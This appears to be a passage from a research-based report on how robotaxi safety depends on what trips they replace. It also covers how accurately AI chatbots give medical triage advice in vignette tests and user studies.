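Waymo's published mileage has more than doubled since then. The company does not list fatal crashes separately, but its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death through June 2026. Open Plans had also counted three at about 220 million miles, including the two fatal crashes above. If there have still been only two fatal crashes, Waymo has had one per 136 million miles, and its death rate by Raifman's method is now lower than the average US driver's.

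Neither result is strong evidence that the robotaxis' death rate differs from the US average. At the average rate, we would expect 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, with a nearly 50% chance of two or more. Over 271.3 million miles, we would expect 3.4 deaths, with about a one-in-three chance of two or fewer.

The method is also biased against Waymo. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the mileage of every vehicle on the road, but a crash involving several vehicles counts in full against Waymo even if its car was stationary. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. Human-driven vehicles in the four urban areas they studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have about a 6 percent chance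 of being in two or fewer.

This is some evidence that Waymo is in fewer fatal crashes than local drivers, but one more crash would weaken it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the period and outside the cities that Waymo's figures cover. Adding that death without adding any miles would raise the 6 percent to 15 percent.

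### From vehicle miles to passenger miles

All the rates so far are per vehicle mile, so they don't adjust for miles driven without a passenger. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), Abdelhalim analysed the reports that Waymo must file with California's regulator. Waymo's cars drove 86 million miles in the state between August 2023 and December 2025, and only 53.6 percent of those miles had a passenger aboard. The average trip carried 1.4 passengers, so each vehicle mile produced about 0.536 × 1.4 = 0.75 passenger miles.

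The table converts Waymo's injury-crash figures to passenger miles. It assumes that private cars and human-driven ride-hailing both have the average local crash rate and carry 1.4 people per trip. That count includes the driver of a private car but not a ride-hailing driver. The table also assumes that 40 percent of ride-hailing miles are empty, rounded down from an estimate of more than 40 percent cited by Abdelhalim.

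| | Injury crashes per million vehicle miles | Passenger miles per vehicle mile | Injury crashes per million passenger miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 | |
| Private car | 3.77 | 1.40 | 2.69 | 67% |
| Human ride-hailing | 3.77 | 0.84 | 4.49 | 80% |

Correcting for empty miles reduces Waymo's advantage over private cars from 82 to 67 percent. Its advantage over ride-hailing hardly changes, because ride-hailing cars also drive without passengers between trips. The number of people in the party doesn't affect the correction as long as the same people would have travelled together anyway.

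Empty miles cut the crash reduction relative to private cars from 68 to about 41 percent, based on figures from Teoh and colleagues. In San Francisco, where they found only 35 percent fewer crashes per vehicle mile, police-reportable crashes would rise by about 21 percent if every robotaxi trip replaced a private car trip and the statewide share of empty miles applied to the city. Injury crashes would still fall by more than half. The increase may come partly from minor human crashes missing from the records, but robotaxis could well cause more minor crashes than the private cars they replace while injuring fewer people.

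Hubbard reports that the share of empty miles rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, possibly because Waymo added cars faster than it gained passengers. At the higher figure, the reduction in injury crashes compared with private cars would be 66 percent.

In New York, the comparison depends on which professional drivers robotaxis replace. Open Plans did not retract its estimates that Waymo drives 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, while the city's Ubers and Lyfts drive 1.49. Adjusting for that difference lowers the revised report's reduction in injury crashes from 62 percent to about 56 percent. Open Plans also warns that robotaxis would find fewer places to park between rides than in California, where they spend an estimated 58 percent of their waiting time parked. If that share fell to 33 percent, their empty miles would rise by 37 percent,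 and the reduction would be about 50 percent. But yellow taxis drive empty 59 percent of the time as they look for passengers, so City Journal calculates that replacing them with robotaxis would cut the miles driven by nearly a third.

Waymo's injury rate is also low partly because its cars are often empty when they crash. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Koopman expects robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, because a taxi always has a driver. This reduction in harm is real when a robotaxi replaces a taxi, since one fewer person is on the road. But when it replaces a private car, the passenger is still on the road, and the empty miles add danger for everyone outside the car. Waymo replies that empty cars cannot explain most of its record, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag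 crashes have fallen just as much.

Whether Waymo's cars raise the number of crashes depends on how much driving they add relative to the driving they replace. Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it argues that its cars could raise the number of crashes only if they increased overall driving by more than 80 percent, since they prevent more than 80 percent of injury crashes.

A better test is the break-even share, the share of passenger miles that must replace human driving for the service to reduce crashes. Suppose Waymo's other passengers would have added no crashes, because they would have stayed at home or taken a train that was running anyway. Based on Waymo's figures, its service then reduces injury crashes if more than about 33 percent of its passenger miles replace private driving, or more than about 20 percent replace human ride-hailing. For all police-reportable crashes, the shares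 are about 59 and 35 percent, based on figures from Teoh and colleagues.

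## What robotaxi and ride-hailing trips replace, and what happens to road deaths

Whether Waymo exceeds these break-even shares depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled, and researchers have little direct evidence about that. They know much more about the passengers of Uber and Lyft, which offer a similar service with human drivers. They have also tried to measure whether road deaths rose or fell in cities after those companies arrived.

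### What Uber and Lyft trips replaced

In 2017, researchers at the University of California, Davis, asked people in large US cities how they would travel if Uber and Lyft were unavailable. Clewlow's summary of her study, *New research on how ride-hailing impact travel behavior*, reports that 49 to 61 percent of ride-hailing trips would have been made by public transport, by bicycle or on foot, or not made at all. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) reports that the survey covered over 4,000 people in seven metropolitan areas, and that only 39 percent would have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi.

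A later Davis study collected data on 7,333 trips by 2,458 riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego and greater Los Angeles between November 2018 and November 2019. UC Davis' *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* reports that about 47 percent of the trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling. Another 5.8 percent would not otherwise have been made, which leaves about 47 percent that replaced other car travel. Riders gave up public transport more often than any other option, according to a passage of the study quoted by 48 Hills (2024), a San Francisco news site. Riders who used pooled rides and had no car at home were the most likely to give it up.

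*What Does Ridesharing Replace?* (Leard and Xing, 2020), a paper for the research institute Resources for the Future, uses a statistical model of how US households choose between ways of travelling, rather than what riders said they would do. Leard and Xing removed ride-hailing from the choices and simulated what the households would do instead. In the simulation, most users would have gone by car or taxi or on foot, though in some large cities many would have taken public transport. The model implies that ride-hailing raised total vehicle miles by 0.08 percent nationally and by 1.38 percent in San Francisco.

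These results conflict less than they seem to, because Leard and Xing divide the added driving by all driving, and ride-hailing is a small part of all driving. If ride-hailing makes up 1 percent of a city's vehicle miles and half of those miles are new, traffic rises by about 0.5 percent. Traffic can therefore rise only slightly even when half of a service's passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train.

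The two Davis studies also sort trips differently. The California figure of 47 percent includes trips that replaced carpools, which the 2017 survey grouped with other car travel. If the later study had also counted carpools as car travel, its share of trips that were new or replaced public transport, walking or cycling would be somewhat below 53 percent, towards the lower end of the 2017 range. Both surveys concentrated on large urban areas, while a national model includes many places with hardly any public transport to replace.

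Estimates for public transport alone vary even more. Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Substitution or Complement?*, list earlier studies in which the share of trips that replaced public transport ranges from about 9 to 47 percent. Among these, surveys of riders found shares of 22 percent in Denver, 33 percent in San Francisco and 38 percent in Santiago. The 47 percent comes from Chicago trip records, which show where people went but not how they would otherwise have travelled, so the researchers had to judge which trips public transport could have served.

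Jin and colleagues used a mapping service to find the best public transport route for each of 16.9 million rides in Shanghai in September 2022. In their main analysis, they counted a ride as a substitute for public transport if the alternative involved no more than 400 metres of walking, two transfers and 15 extra minutes, and met a limit on relative cost. About 9 percent of rides qualified, but other reasonable limits gave figures from 5 to 22 percent. This method can overstate the displacement share, because some people who could have taken a bus would have driven, or understate it, because some people would have put up with a slow bus.

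Ride-hailing can also complement public transport when people use it to reach a station. Clewlow found that it seemed to increase commuter rail use but reduce bus use, with a net fall of 6 percent in public transport use. In the surveys that Jin and colleagues list, only 1 percent of trips in Denver and 3 percent in Santiago connected with public transport. In Shanghai in 2022, about 9 percent did, as large a share as the trips that substituted for public transport.

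The evidence suggests that 40 to 50 percent of ride-hailing trips in US cities replaced some kind of car travel, but that evidence is old. An important difference is that robotaxi passengers can choose Uber or Lyft instead, an option the first ride-hailing passengers did not have.

### What robotaxi passengers would otherwise have done

Robotaxi passengers are still a small and unusual group. In a USC Schaeffer Center survey, 5 percent of Los Angeles residents said they had used a robotaxi in the past year, while about 28 percent had used a ride-hailing service with human drivers. Robotaxi users were more often young and well educated. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Scaling Shared Autonomous Vehicle Services*, which announces a new study, describes the evidence on adoption of such services as limited. Most earlier research was based on people who had little or no experience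 of them.

Surveys in cities with working robotaxis have mostly asked why people use them. Abdelhalim cites a 2026 San Francisco study by Greifenstein and colleagues as evidence that individuals are interested in robotaxis but wider social acceptance lags behind. This finding about attitudes cannot be used to calculate the share of robotaxi trips that replaced each alternative mode of travel.

Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed people in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. Of the 336 people who gave usable responses, 60 percent had ridden in a robotaxi. Each respondent considered ten hypothetical trips of 4 to 18 kilometres and ranked four ways of making them: robotaxi, human-driven taxi, public transport and private car. Cai and Wang used the answers to study which attitudes predict a preference for robotaxis.

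The same rankings could give a rough estimate of displacement. If someone ranks the robotaxi first and the bus second, the robotaxi would probably replace the bus. But respondents could not choose to walk, cycle or stay at home, so the survey would miss induced use entirely. Subsidies also kept Wuhan's robotaxi fares at about a third of normal taxi fares at the time. A service that cheap may draw more people from buses than Waymo does.

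In a Waymo survey of its own riders, 36 percent of those in San Francisco said they had used Waymo to connect to other public transport, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. This shows that robotaxis sometimes complement public transport, but the figure is a share of riders, not rides, so it includes someone who took one Waymo to a station and fifty across town.

Commercial spending data are more informative. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts from established Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company, which sells market data, compared 268 riders who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

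| Average rides per person | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters: Uber, Lyft and Waymo | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Non-adopters: Uber and Lyft | 12.9 | 11.4 |

Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among people who started using Waymo, only slightly more than the 13.2 percent drop among everyone else.

The figures also give a rough estimate of what the Waymo rides replaced. Adopters took 25 rides each in early 2026, about 16 with Uber and the rest with Waymo or Lyft, so at most nine were with Waymo. If their total ride-hailing had otherwise fallen as it did among non-adopters, they would have taken about 20 rides, which would make about five of the Waymo rides extra. Those five, more than half of the adopters' Waymo rides, would have replaced something other than Uber or Lyft, such as a private car, a train or staying at home.

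This estimate could easily be wrong. YipitData describes its results as associations, and the adopters chose to try Waymo. Someone who has just sold a car or moved downtown may start using Waymo and take more rides of every kind. The adopters had also taken 72 percent more Uber trips than the others before they tried Waymo.

Data from drivers, by contrast, seem to suggest that robotaxis are taking passengers from human drivers. Gridwise (2026), a company that sells an app and data to ride-hailing drivers, found that drivers' trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in five robotaxi cities as in the country as a whole between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, uses Gridwise's figures to report that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. But trips per hour also fall when more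 people sign up to drive, and Gridwise acknowledges in a later analysis that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other market changes. Uber use also fell among people who never rode in a Waymo, which suggests that something else was reducing demand in these cities.

*Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco*, a research project using data from September 2023 to August 2024, found higher demand in places that were easier to walk around and had more jobs and a greater mix of land uses. People there can often walk or take a bus, but they may also struggle to park, so robotaxis could be replacing trips on foot, by bus or by private car.

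None of this gives an evaluator a reliable displacement share. A company with Waymo's customer list could ask a random sample of riders, just after each trip, what they would have done without it.

### Did ride-hailing raise or lower road deaths?

An evaluator can measure deaths directly instead of surveying passengers. If a service launches in enough cities at different times, the change in deaths after each launch includes the effects of replaced trips, added trips and miles driven without passengers. Economists have tried this with Uber and Lyft and reached opposite conclusions.

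Barrios and colleagues studied 2,970 US cities and towns from 2001 to 2016, of which 1,199 got ride-hailing before 2017. They compared the change in fatal crashes after each launch with the change over the same period in places without ride-hailing. They adjusted for differences between places, national changes in each quarter, and a separate long-run trend in each place.

Road deaths rose by about 3 percent after ride-hailing arrived, or roughly 987 deaths a year according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists rose by a similar percentage, so people who never used the service bore some of the harm. The increase was concentrated in large cities and in places where many people had used public transport, which is consistent with riders switching from trains and buses. Traffic and delays also grew, and new car registrations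 rose by 3 percent, perhaps because people bought cars to drive for Uber.

Anderson and Davis had better data on how much people used the service. Uber gave them monthly trip counts for every census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, except in New York and Seattle. Uber left those cities out because they publish their own counts, which outsiders could have used to work out the company's confidential figures. Anderson and Davis tested whether deaths fell further where Uber trips grew faster. They estimated that Uber reduced alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1 percent (214 lives saved in 2019) and all road deaths by 4.0 percent (494 lives saved). Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) gives the abstract of a revised version of their paper, which puts the overall reduction at 5.4 percent in areas where ride-hailing operates.

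Earlier studies based on Uber's launch dates found increases, decreases and no change in road deaths. Anderson and Davis attribute this disagreement to the use of launch dates. Uber might launch in a metropolitan area and remain rare in most of its neighbourhoods for years, and whether it had launched explained less than 3 percent of the variation in the number of trips. When Anderson and Davis used launch dates themselves, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, none statistically significant.

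A poor measure of use cannot be the whole explanation, because it should usually make an effect harder to detect, and Barrios and colleagues found a clear increase in deaths. They also estimated how heavily people used ride-hailing from how often they searched Google for terms such as "Uber" and "Lyft", and found that deaths rose as searches did.

The two teams also chose different comparisons. Barrios and colleagues included 1,771 places that had no ride-hailing by the end of 2016. Anderson and Davis left out areas that Uber never reached, because they thought less urban places were a poor guide to what would have happened in cities. If road deaths were rising in big cities for other reasons, such as more people using smartphones while driving, Barrios and colleagues could have wrongly attributed the rise to ride-hailing. They tried to rule this out by controlling for the size of the local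 mobile phone industry and for searches about smartphones, but these are indirect measures.

Barrios and colleagues also found a fall in alcohol-related deaths, but it disappeared when they added a separate trend for each city. They attribute this to a change in how the federal crash database classified drunk-driving crashes from 2008. That change cannot explain Anderson and Davis's main result, because their comparison began in 2012.

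Anderson and Davis's study is also open to doubt, because Uber did not grow at random and places where it grew quickly may have been getting safer anyway. Their best evidence against this is that they found no effect between 8 am and 5 pm. Better roads, newer cars and better hospitals should reduce deaths by day as well as by night, so they are unlikely to explain a fall confined to the hours when people drink. But the study leaves out New York, which matters because Barrios and colleagues found the largest increases in road deaths in big cities with a lot of public transport.

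Leard and Xing estimate that ride-hailing raised vehicle miles by 0.08 percent nationally and 1.38 percent in San Francisco. If they are right, extra driving at the average risk would raise deaths by about the same percentages, and even the San Francisco figure is less than half of the 3 percent increase. For deaths to rise by 3 percent, ride-hailing drivers would have to be much more dangerous than average or endanger others in some other way, such as by stopping suddenly in traffic. Barrios and colleagues do find that the increase persists after they control for miles driven, and that it involves the newer four-door cars that ride-hailing companies accept.

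Ride-hailing can add to total driving and still reduce deaths if it replaces a small amount of drunk driving. Marginal Revolution cites an estimate that a legally drunk driver is 13 times as likely as a sober one to cause a fatal crash. At that ratio, a city where ride-hailing adds 1.38 percent to total driving would have no net change in deaths if the service also prevented drunk driving equal to about 0.1 percent of all miles. This and the daytime result favour a fall in deaths, at least outside New York, but the evidence is not strong enough to settle the question.

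There have been a few natural experiments. Anderson and Davis cite a study of four cities where Uber stopped operating and later came back. Alcohol-related crashes fell in Portland after Uber returned, but not in Las Vegas, Reno or San Antonio.

Road deaths are also only part of total harm. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2021), an economics blog, points out that a cheap ride home lowers the cost of a night at a bar, so people drink more, which may lead to more violence and worse health. A study of crashes would count the reduction in drunk driving but not the hospital visits caused by heavier drinking.

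Robotaxis may reduce road deaths less than Uber did, even though they also take drunk people home and crash less often, because many people who would once have driven home drunk already take an Uber. Replacing that Uber with a robotaxi reduces the risk only by the difference between the robotaxi and a sober driver. A robotaxi provides the larger benefit of replacing a drunk driver only for people who would not have called an Uber, perhaps because of the price or because they did not want to ride with a stranger.

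### How dangerous are the alternatives?

Rail is far safer than any car. The Next Mile's *Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?*, whose author discloses working in public transport, compares Waymo with BART, the San Francisco area's regional railway. Waymo had 0.331 moderate or worse injuries per million passenger miles, while BART had 0.033 injuries and deaths, about a tenth as many.

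BART's and Waymo's injury categories do not match exactly. BART reports an injury when someone leaves the scene for treatment, so the author used Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA to estimate that 30 percent of the company's injury crashes were similarly severe. Most of the BART injuries came from assaults and similar incidents rather than train movement, and the author excluded suicides. Even counting only Waymo's crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo's rate was 2.6 times BART's. A private car has about three times Waymo's injury-crash rate per passenger mile, so these figures imply that BART is roughly 30 times safer than a private car.

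The Next Mile also estimates that BART prevented about 900 moderate injuries within San Francisco in 2019 and that Waymo prevented about 25 in 2024. Both estimates assume a displacement share of 100 percent, meaning that every passenger would otherwise have travelled in a human-driven car, though the author acknowledges that some would have walked, cycled or taken a bus. The comparison shows how much safer a railway makes a city that would otherwise depend on cars, but not how the risk of injury changes when someone switches from BART to Waymo.

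When someone switches from a train to a robotaxi or ride-hailing car, an evaluator needs to know how much the switch reduces harm from rail travel, which is less than the railway's average harm per passenger. The train runs whether or not that person is aboard, so anyone on the tracks faces the same danger and only the passenger's own risk disappears. One passenger more or less does not change a bus's route either, so the danger to pedestrians and cyclists stays the same. Treating the displaced risk of public transport as zero is therefore a good approximation for the ride itself, though it leaves out the walk to the stop.

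Walking and cycling are different because they mostly endanger the traveller. A pedestrian is unlikely to injure anyone else but has no protection from cars. In the areas Anderson and Davis studied, 26 percent of road deaths were in crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. Per mile, walking and cycling are generally more dangerous to the traveller than riding in a car. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk may therefore be safer for the passenger but add danger for everyone else on the street.

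Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California for 4.08 million rides in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.2 miles per ride. Passengers were aboard for an average of 4.25 miles per ride, which leaves about 3.9 empty miles. If a one-mile ride needs the same empty driving as the average ride, it adds 4.9 vehicle miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million vehicle miles, a million such rides would cause about 3.3 injury crashes. With an average of 1.4 passengers per ride, replacing one-mile walks with these rides reduces injuries only if walking causes more than about 2.3 injuries per million miles walked. Walking home along an unlit road with no pavement could easily be that dangerous, but a daytime walk through a park almost certainly is not.

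### How many passenger miles must come from cars?

These figures allow a rough break-even calculation. Each mile a Waymo car drives in California yields about 0.75 passenger miles, as calculated earlier, so a passenger mile takes about 1.33 vehicle miles. Suppose private cars carry 1.5 people on average, a round figure close to what US travel surveys usually find. A passenger mile by private car then takes about 0.67 vehicle miles, half as many as by Waymo.

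Suppose also that Waymo has 68 percent fewer crashes per vehicle mile, the figure for crashes serious enough to report to police. If a human driver's crash rate is 1, Waymo's is 0.32, and a passenger mile by Waymo carries a crash risk of 0.32 × 1.33 = 0.43, compared with 0.67 by private car. If public transport, walking and staying at home count as zero risk, the break-even share is 0.43 / 0.67, or about 64 percent.

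Replacing human ride-hailing is easier to justify because each passenger mile displaced removes nearly twice as much driving. At the 0.84 passenger miles per vehicle mile assumed earlier, each ride-hailing passenger mile takes 1.19 vehicle miles.

| Type of crash | Reduction per vehicle mile | Break-even share if the rest of the miles displace no risk: private cars | Break-even share if the rest of the miles displace no risk: human ride-hailing |
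|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 68% | 64% | 36% |
| Injury | 82% | 36% | 20% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 10% | 6% |

The shares for private cars are slightly higher than the 59 and 33 percent given earlier, which assumed that the same 1.4 people would have shared one car. The new shares assume that the displaced cars would have been a little fuller. It is hard to say which assumption is better without knowing who travels with whom.

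Uncertainty about the crash rate matters more. Across the confidence interval for the 68 percent reduction, the break-even share for private cars ranges from 50 to 80 percent. For serious crashes, the break-even share is 10 percent, but that figure is based on only about three crashes. If Waymo's true rate were at the top of the 95 percent interval for that count, the share would be about 29 percent.

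Most robotaxi services will replace both private cars and human ride-hailing. The next table shows how many crashes Waymo would prevent for every 100 crashes its cars are in, under three patterns of displacement. Total crashes fall if the number is above 100.

| What the passenger miles replace | Police-reportable crashes prevented | Injury crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 39% private cars, as in the least favourable reading of the 2017 survey | 61 | 108 |
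| 47% private cars, as in the California study | 74 | 131 |
| 50% human ride-hailing, 24% private cars | 176 | 314 |

If robotaxis drew passengers from the same modes of travel as the early Uber, they would increase police-reportable crashes and slightly reduce injury crashes. If some passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber and the rest followed the California pattern, police-reportable crashes would fall once about 13 percent of passenger miles replaced human ride-hailing. With the less favourable 2017 pattern, the threshold is about 18 percent. YipitData's receipts are consistent with shares above and below these thresholds, so they do not show whether police-reportable crashes would rise. Even at the cautious figure of 29 percent, the break-even share for serious crashes is below the 39 percent in the 2017 survey.

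New York data provide a check that does not rely on passengers' accounts of how they would otherwise have travelled. Barrios and colleagues cite a report that ride-hailing companies there added 2.8 miles of driving for every mile of personal driving they removed. A service with that effect would need 64 percent fewer crashes per vehicle mile to keep total crashes from rising, since 1 − 1/2.8 = 0.64. Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles empty than the ride-hailing cars in that report, which raises the required reduction to about 68 percent. That is almost exactly the measured reduction in police-reportable crashes and well below the reduction in injury crashes.

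Averages also hide the effect of short trips. With 3.9 empty miles per ride, a robotaxi that replaces a private car reduces police-reportable crashes only if the ride is longer than about 1.8 miles, and injury crashes only if it is longer than about 0.9 miles. A company could therefore improve safety without changing how its cars drive, by parking them closer to their next passengers or charging more for very short trips.

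Several simplifications in the calculation make robotaxis look worse than they are. It assigns no risk to walking and cycling. It treats shares of trips as shares of miles, although the walks that robotaxis replace are shorter than the drives. It also leaves out driving in search of parking, which the research review *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation* lists among the miles a ride can eliminate. Such driving may be common, since Clewlow found that parking was the main reason people in cities took a ride instead of driving. Finally, the calculation assumes that displaced drivers are average, when some would have been drunk.

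Other simplifications favour robotaxis. The calculation applies one crash reduction everywhere, although the measured reduction in police-reportable crashes was about half as large in San Francisco. It also uses the share of empty miles up to 2025. At the share Hubbard reports for the third quarter of 2026, the two thresholds for private cars rise from 64 to 66 percent and from 36 to 37 percent.

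The assumption that human ride-hailing drivers crash as often as the average local driver could be wrong in either direction, and so could the assumption that people's other habits stay the same. Someone who can rely on robotaxis may sell their car and then take the train more often, while a transit agency that loses passengers may cut services and lead other passengers to drive instead.

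## AI medical triage: how accurate, and compared with whom?

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Nurses on telephone helplines do this, and so does a parent whose child has a fever at midnight. Chatbots now offer triage advice to anyone who describes a symptom. As with robotaxis, whether the advice reduces harm depends on what it replaces, but researchers have no measure comparable to a crash rate. They usually test chatbots on vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient, and compare the answers with those of a panel of doctors.

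Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. Under-triage mainly endangers the patient, since someone who waits a day with a stroke may die or miss the chance of treatment. Over-triage wastes the patient's time and money, and Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* that it can also overcrowd emergency departments. It can therefore harm other patients, who may never have used a chatbot.

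A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anyone. One old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came close to doing this when Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 vignettes to 22 ChatGPT models ten times each. It got 247 of its 450 answers wrong, all of them too cautious.

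Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Those 45 vignettes came from real people who had asked online whether to seek care, and the mix roughly matched how often such cases occur. Two were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor less urgently, and 13 needed no doctor. A chatbot that missed both emergencies but judged every other case correctly would be 96 percent accurate.

### The ChatGPT Health test

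OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it with 960 messages over the following days. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

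Three doctors had set the correct level in advance. In the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency messages (51.6 percent) and over-triaged 83 of 128 non-urgent ones (64.8 percent). Most over-triage was by one level, and ChatGPT Health told none of the non-urgent patients to go to an emergency department. For the 1,000 people in the mix above, these rates would mean about 23 missed emergencies and 187 unnecessary appointments.

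The 52 percent figure for emergencies comes from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Across both sets, it missed 17 percent of emergencies, or about 8 in the group of 1,000. Neither percentage is an estimate for real users, because the vignettes were not chosen to match how often each emergency occurs.

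Other results are harder to attribute to the choice of emergencies. In one case, a 27-year-old patient wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the message that gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 that added normal test results. The test results were irrelevant to the risk of suicide. Test results were more helpful in non-urgent cases, where they cut over-triage from 95 to 34 percent, but few people at home with a sore throat have them when they ask a chatbot about it.

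In an NPR report, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT. The study's instructions were certainly artificial, since they required the answer to be one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such instructions matter. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the original vignettes, either in the original wording or rewritten as a patient might write them. The models answered with a letter or in their own words. Two of the six then converted all the free-text answers, including their own, to the same four levels. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

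| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | 21% | 50% |

These results support OpenAI's point that the format matters, but on these vignettes the more natural format produced more apparent errors. An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect. On an asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in at most 24 percent of forced-choice answers but recommended it every time in free text.

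The answers scored as errors are more reassuring than the error count. In the patient-style free-text test, every answer scored as under-triage was only one level too low. The models typically told the ketoacidosis patient without test results to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe and also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases that ChatGPT Health missed. One reviewer cannot settle that disagreement. But without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 32 emergency messages, or 16 percent. All five were about a ketoacidosis patient whose message included blood results.

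Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and the six models they did test may behave differently. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions. The 51.6 percent under-triage rate comes from all 16 variations of each vignette.

### Other models and other illnesses

Mental health emergencies are harder to define because there is often no measurement to check. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent), each time advising care within 24 to 48 hours. They were much less accurate across all cases, and 97 percent of their errors were too cautious. Each message contained everything needed for the decision, and the median length was 564 words, far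 more than most people would type about their own crisis.

Fifty clinicians rated the same cases, and two clinicians rating the same patient agreed only 63 percent of the time. An answer scored as an error in such a test can therefore be one that many clinicians would have given. Part of the apparent gap between any chatbot's score and a perfect score comes from clinicians' disagreement about the right answer.

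*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions and found larger differences between them. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8 percent), compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (16 percent) and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1 (22 percent). With so few responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2 to 19 percent.

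Newer models are not always better at triage. Among the 22 ChatGPT models that Kopka and colleagues tested, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the most accurate, at 74 percent. GPT-5.2, tested in January 2026, was among the newest, and with reasoning switched on, 216 of its 217 errors were too cautious. All the models except GPT-5 identified the test's two emergencies every time, but two cases are too few to show that any of the models is safe.

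*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing triage, raises the problem that a long answer can combine home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so a worried reader can find support for either staying at home or going to hospital. Each statement may be medically correct, but the reader still has to decide what to do, and letter grades conceal this problem.

### Models alone and people using them

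All the tests so far score the model's answer, not what patients do with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what people decided after using a chatbot in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from Oxford. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked which service the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

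| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than people using the models | no significant difference |

The control group matters because it shows what people would have decided without the chatbot. Bean and colleagues found that the models nearly always identified a relevant condition when tested alone, but that most people using them chose the wrong service. Without a control group, they might have concluded that chatbots mislead people. The control group did no better at choosing a service, so the chatbots had no measurable effect on that decision. They did seem to make people worse at identifying relevant conditions, since the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group.

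"No measurable amount" could still include a real difference of four or five percentage points in the choice of service, which this study, with 600 responses in each group, could easily have missed. For a product with millions of users, that would be a large effect in either direction.

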